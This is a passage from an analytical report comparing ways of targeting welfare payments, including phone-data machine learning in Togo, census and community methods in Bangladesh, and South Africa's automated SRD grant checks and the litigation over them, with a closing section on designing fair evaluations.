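| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | Not tested | 37% |

A proxy means test uses things an interviewer can check, such as the number of rooms and the material of the roof, to predict how much a household consumes. Togo could not use one because it had no recent register of every household.

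Phone records reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with the geographic methods the government was considering, according to the published summary. These percentages are relative: the error rate fell from 52% to 50% at the low end and from 67% to 53% at the high end. Compared with methods that need a full register, phone records raised exclusion errors by 9–35%. The rural results also rely on a weaker measure of poverty than the national ones. The phone survey did not measure consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test to decide who was truly poor, and that test explains only about half of the variation in consumption.

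The table's figures all exclude people without phones. These people could not receive Novissi, which paid through mobile money, and the researchers compared the methods only among phone users. In the national survey, they could match 4,171 of 6,171 households (68%) to phone records. If the other households were equally likely to be poor, phone targeting would reach 34% of all poor households (50% of 68%) and miss 66%. The true share missed was probably higher, because households that gave no phone number consumed an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Some households that gave no number may have had a phone but declined to share the number.

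That 66% can't fairly be compared with the 52% for canton targeting, because the 52% also leaves out households without phones. A programme that handed out cash in the poorest cantons could pay those households, but on the same budget it would have to pay fewer phone owners. Phone targeting led by only two percentage points in the national simulation, so its lead could easily disappear once households without phones were included. It led by more in the rural programme, 8 to 14 points, but only half of rural adults owned a phone.

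*Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that the method did not unfairly disadvantage women. But this fairness check also covered only households with phone records, and in rural areas 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men.

Everyone had to register for Novissi, so it does not show that a model can find people who never apply. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register and only about 29% succeeded, although the programme had advertised on the radio, by text message and through community leaders. Registering took an average of four attempts. These losses could have happened with almost any method of choosing among applicants, which supports the defenders' point that the model was only one source of exclusion. But phone targeting added a further loss, because 27% of the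 registered phone numbers had no recent activity and could not be scored. Perhaps some people had bought a new SIM card to apply.

Phone targeting also needs recent data. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old, the share of payments going to the poorest people fell by 10–14%, a loss nearly as large as the method's gain over geographic targeting.

### Comparing targeted and universal payments

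A universal payment has an exclusion error of zero if it really reaches everyone. But the same budget then gives each person less, which the exclusion error does not show. Aiken and colleagues compared the total benefit instead, using

total welfare = Σ (*y*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)^(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*), with *ρ* = 3,

where *y*ᵢ is what person *i* consumes and *b*ᵢ is the payment. With this formula, a small payment does eight times as much good for someone who consumes $1 a day as for someone who consumes $2. The rural budget of $4 million would have given each of 154,238 registered people about $26, or about $89 each if only 29% received it. All the targeting methods produced more welfare than the universal payment, provided the programme chose the number of recipients well.

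This is good evidence that targeting can be worth its mistakes, but it omits the main argument for universal payments, which is that they can reach people without a record. The simulated payment went only to people already in the phone data, so the comparison didn't count the benefit of reaching anyone else. Including households without phones would make the comparison more favourable to a universal payment, if the government could deliver it in cash.

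### House visits, neighbours and phones in Bangladesh

The later study by Aiken and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison because it started with a door-to-door census. In 2023, staff listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages in southern Bangladesh, including those without a phone. GiveDirectly then paid about $300 each to 22,000 households. The researchers measured consumption in a random sample of about 5,000 households and compared three ways of identifying the poorest 21%.

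The proxy means test was the most accurate. Phone records came second, ahead of community-based targeting, in which 12 to 25 residents met in each neighbourhood and agreed on the poorest households. The researchers matched phone records to 94% of the surveyed households, which left far fewer without a usable record than in Togo.

Measuring need by consumption may have made the community meetings look less accurate than they were. The meetings were more likely than the other methods to choose widows and widowers. Choosing a widow who consumes slightly too much to be among the poorest counts as a mistake, even if her neighbours know that she has debts or that her son is about to leave. Asking neighbours privately about each household was about as accurate as using phone records, so accuracy also depends on how neighbours are asked.

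The best method also depends on the budget. Suppose visits cost $5 per household and a programme must screen 100,000 households. Visits would use half of a $1 million budget, and a less accurate but cheaper phone model might do more good. With a $20 million budget, visits would use only 2.5% of the money. Using real costs and data on programmes around the world, Aiken and colleagues estimated that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

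Agencies can also combine methods. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a study in Afghanistan in which phone records alone worked about as well as survey-based measures. Combining the two gave a 78% chance of identifying the poor household in a pair where only one was poor. *Poverty Mapping* also warns that households without phones may include the most marginalised people.

### The South African grant case

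The largest of these disputes concerns South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020 and pays R370 a month (about $23) to people with no income or other grant. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the social security agency automatically checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley reports in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

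*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that about 8 million people now receive the grant. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. If that estimate still holds, the exclusion error is at least 56%, even if every recipient qualifies. But this figure does not show how many people the checks wrongly refused, because it also includes people who never applied.

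Some of the people who miss out are unrecorded. Someone with no phone or internet access cannot apply online, so the system has no application from them. Others have a record that is wrong. The bank check could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. If a woman's brother sends her R1,000 to pass on to their mother, she may look as if she has an income. This error cannot affect an applicant without a bank account.

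These problems need different solutions. In-person applications would help the person without a phone, but not the woman with the R1,000 deposit if staff sent her form through the same bank check. She needs someone to look at the deposit and accept her explanation. More bank data could make her position worse, because there would be more deposits to misread.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court found several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. He ordered the government to accept in-person applications, raise the grant over time and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living. He said the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior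 purpose' to exclude people*).

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The two groups told the judges that the databases had a 33% error rate and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). These figures come from one side, but if a third of the database refusals were wrong, a working appeals process should overturn far more than 1% of the decisions people challenge.

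The National Treasury replied that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly shut out people without phones or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks and other assistance were enough (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The finance minister argued that the state could not afford to do more (Nemakonde, 2026, *Sassa SRD grant*). A limited budget is a reason to limit the number of recipients, but it does not justify how the system selects them. If the country can pay only 8 million people, it still matters whether the checks leave out people in greater need than those who get the money.

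The court had not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 but delayed a permanent policy on income support until the court rules.

The case gives good reasons to distrust online-only applications and checks that people cannot effectively challenge. It is weaker evidence on whether automated checks exclude more people than other methods, because neither side's reported figures compare them with, say, local staff interviewing the same applicants on the same budget.

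### What a fair test needs

To make that comparison, an evaluator has to find people without using the records under test. A door-to-door census like the one in Bangladesh would work for people with homes, and respondent-driven sampling could add homeless people. Interviewers should assess everyone's need in the same way before looking up who is in the records, so that a person's file can't influence the assessment.

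Each method should also have the same total budget, including running costs. If committees cost $50,000 more to run than a model, they should have $50,000 less to give away. The evaluator should test the methods in different places, assigned at random, because a simulation cannot show who will hear about a programme or manage to register. In Togo, many people missed out at those steps, before the model had any effect.

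The evaluator then needs to know what happened to everyone in the sample, including people no method selected. Vajiac and colleagues planned a trial that would select tenants using the current process and the model, then randomly choose which of them received financial help. Among tenants who received none, comparing those selected by each method would show which method found people at greater risk. The difference in outcomes between tenants who did and didn't receive help would show how much the money helped.

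Withholding rent money at random is hard to defend, so the researchers considered comparing people who sought help when funds were available with people who sought it when funds had run out. An earlier study in Chicago did this and found that people who called when money was available were 76% less likely to become homeless over the next six months. But neither version of the planned trial would follow people whom both methods missed. To include them, the county would have to interview a random sample of tenants and find them again a year later, wherever they were living.

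A sample would have to be large to show which method leaves out more people in need. If interviewers visited 400 randomly chosen residents of the two districts, they would find about 90 people in need, of whom about 22 would have no record. Their estimate of each method's exclusion error would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, too wide to distinguish the model's 67% from the committees' 63%. They could learn more about unrecorded people by taking more of the sample from district B, where 100 of the 110 unrecorded people in need live, and then weighting the answers to correct for B's larger share.
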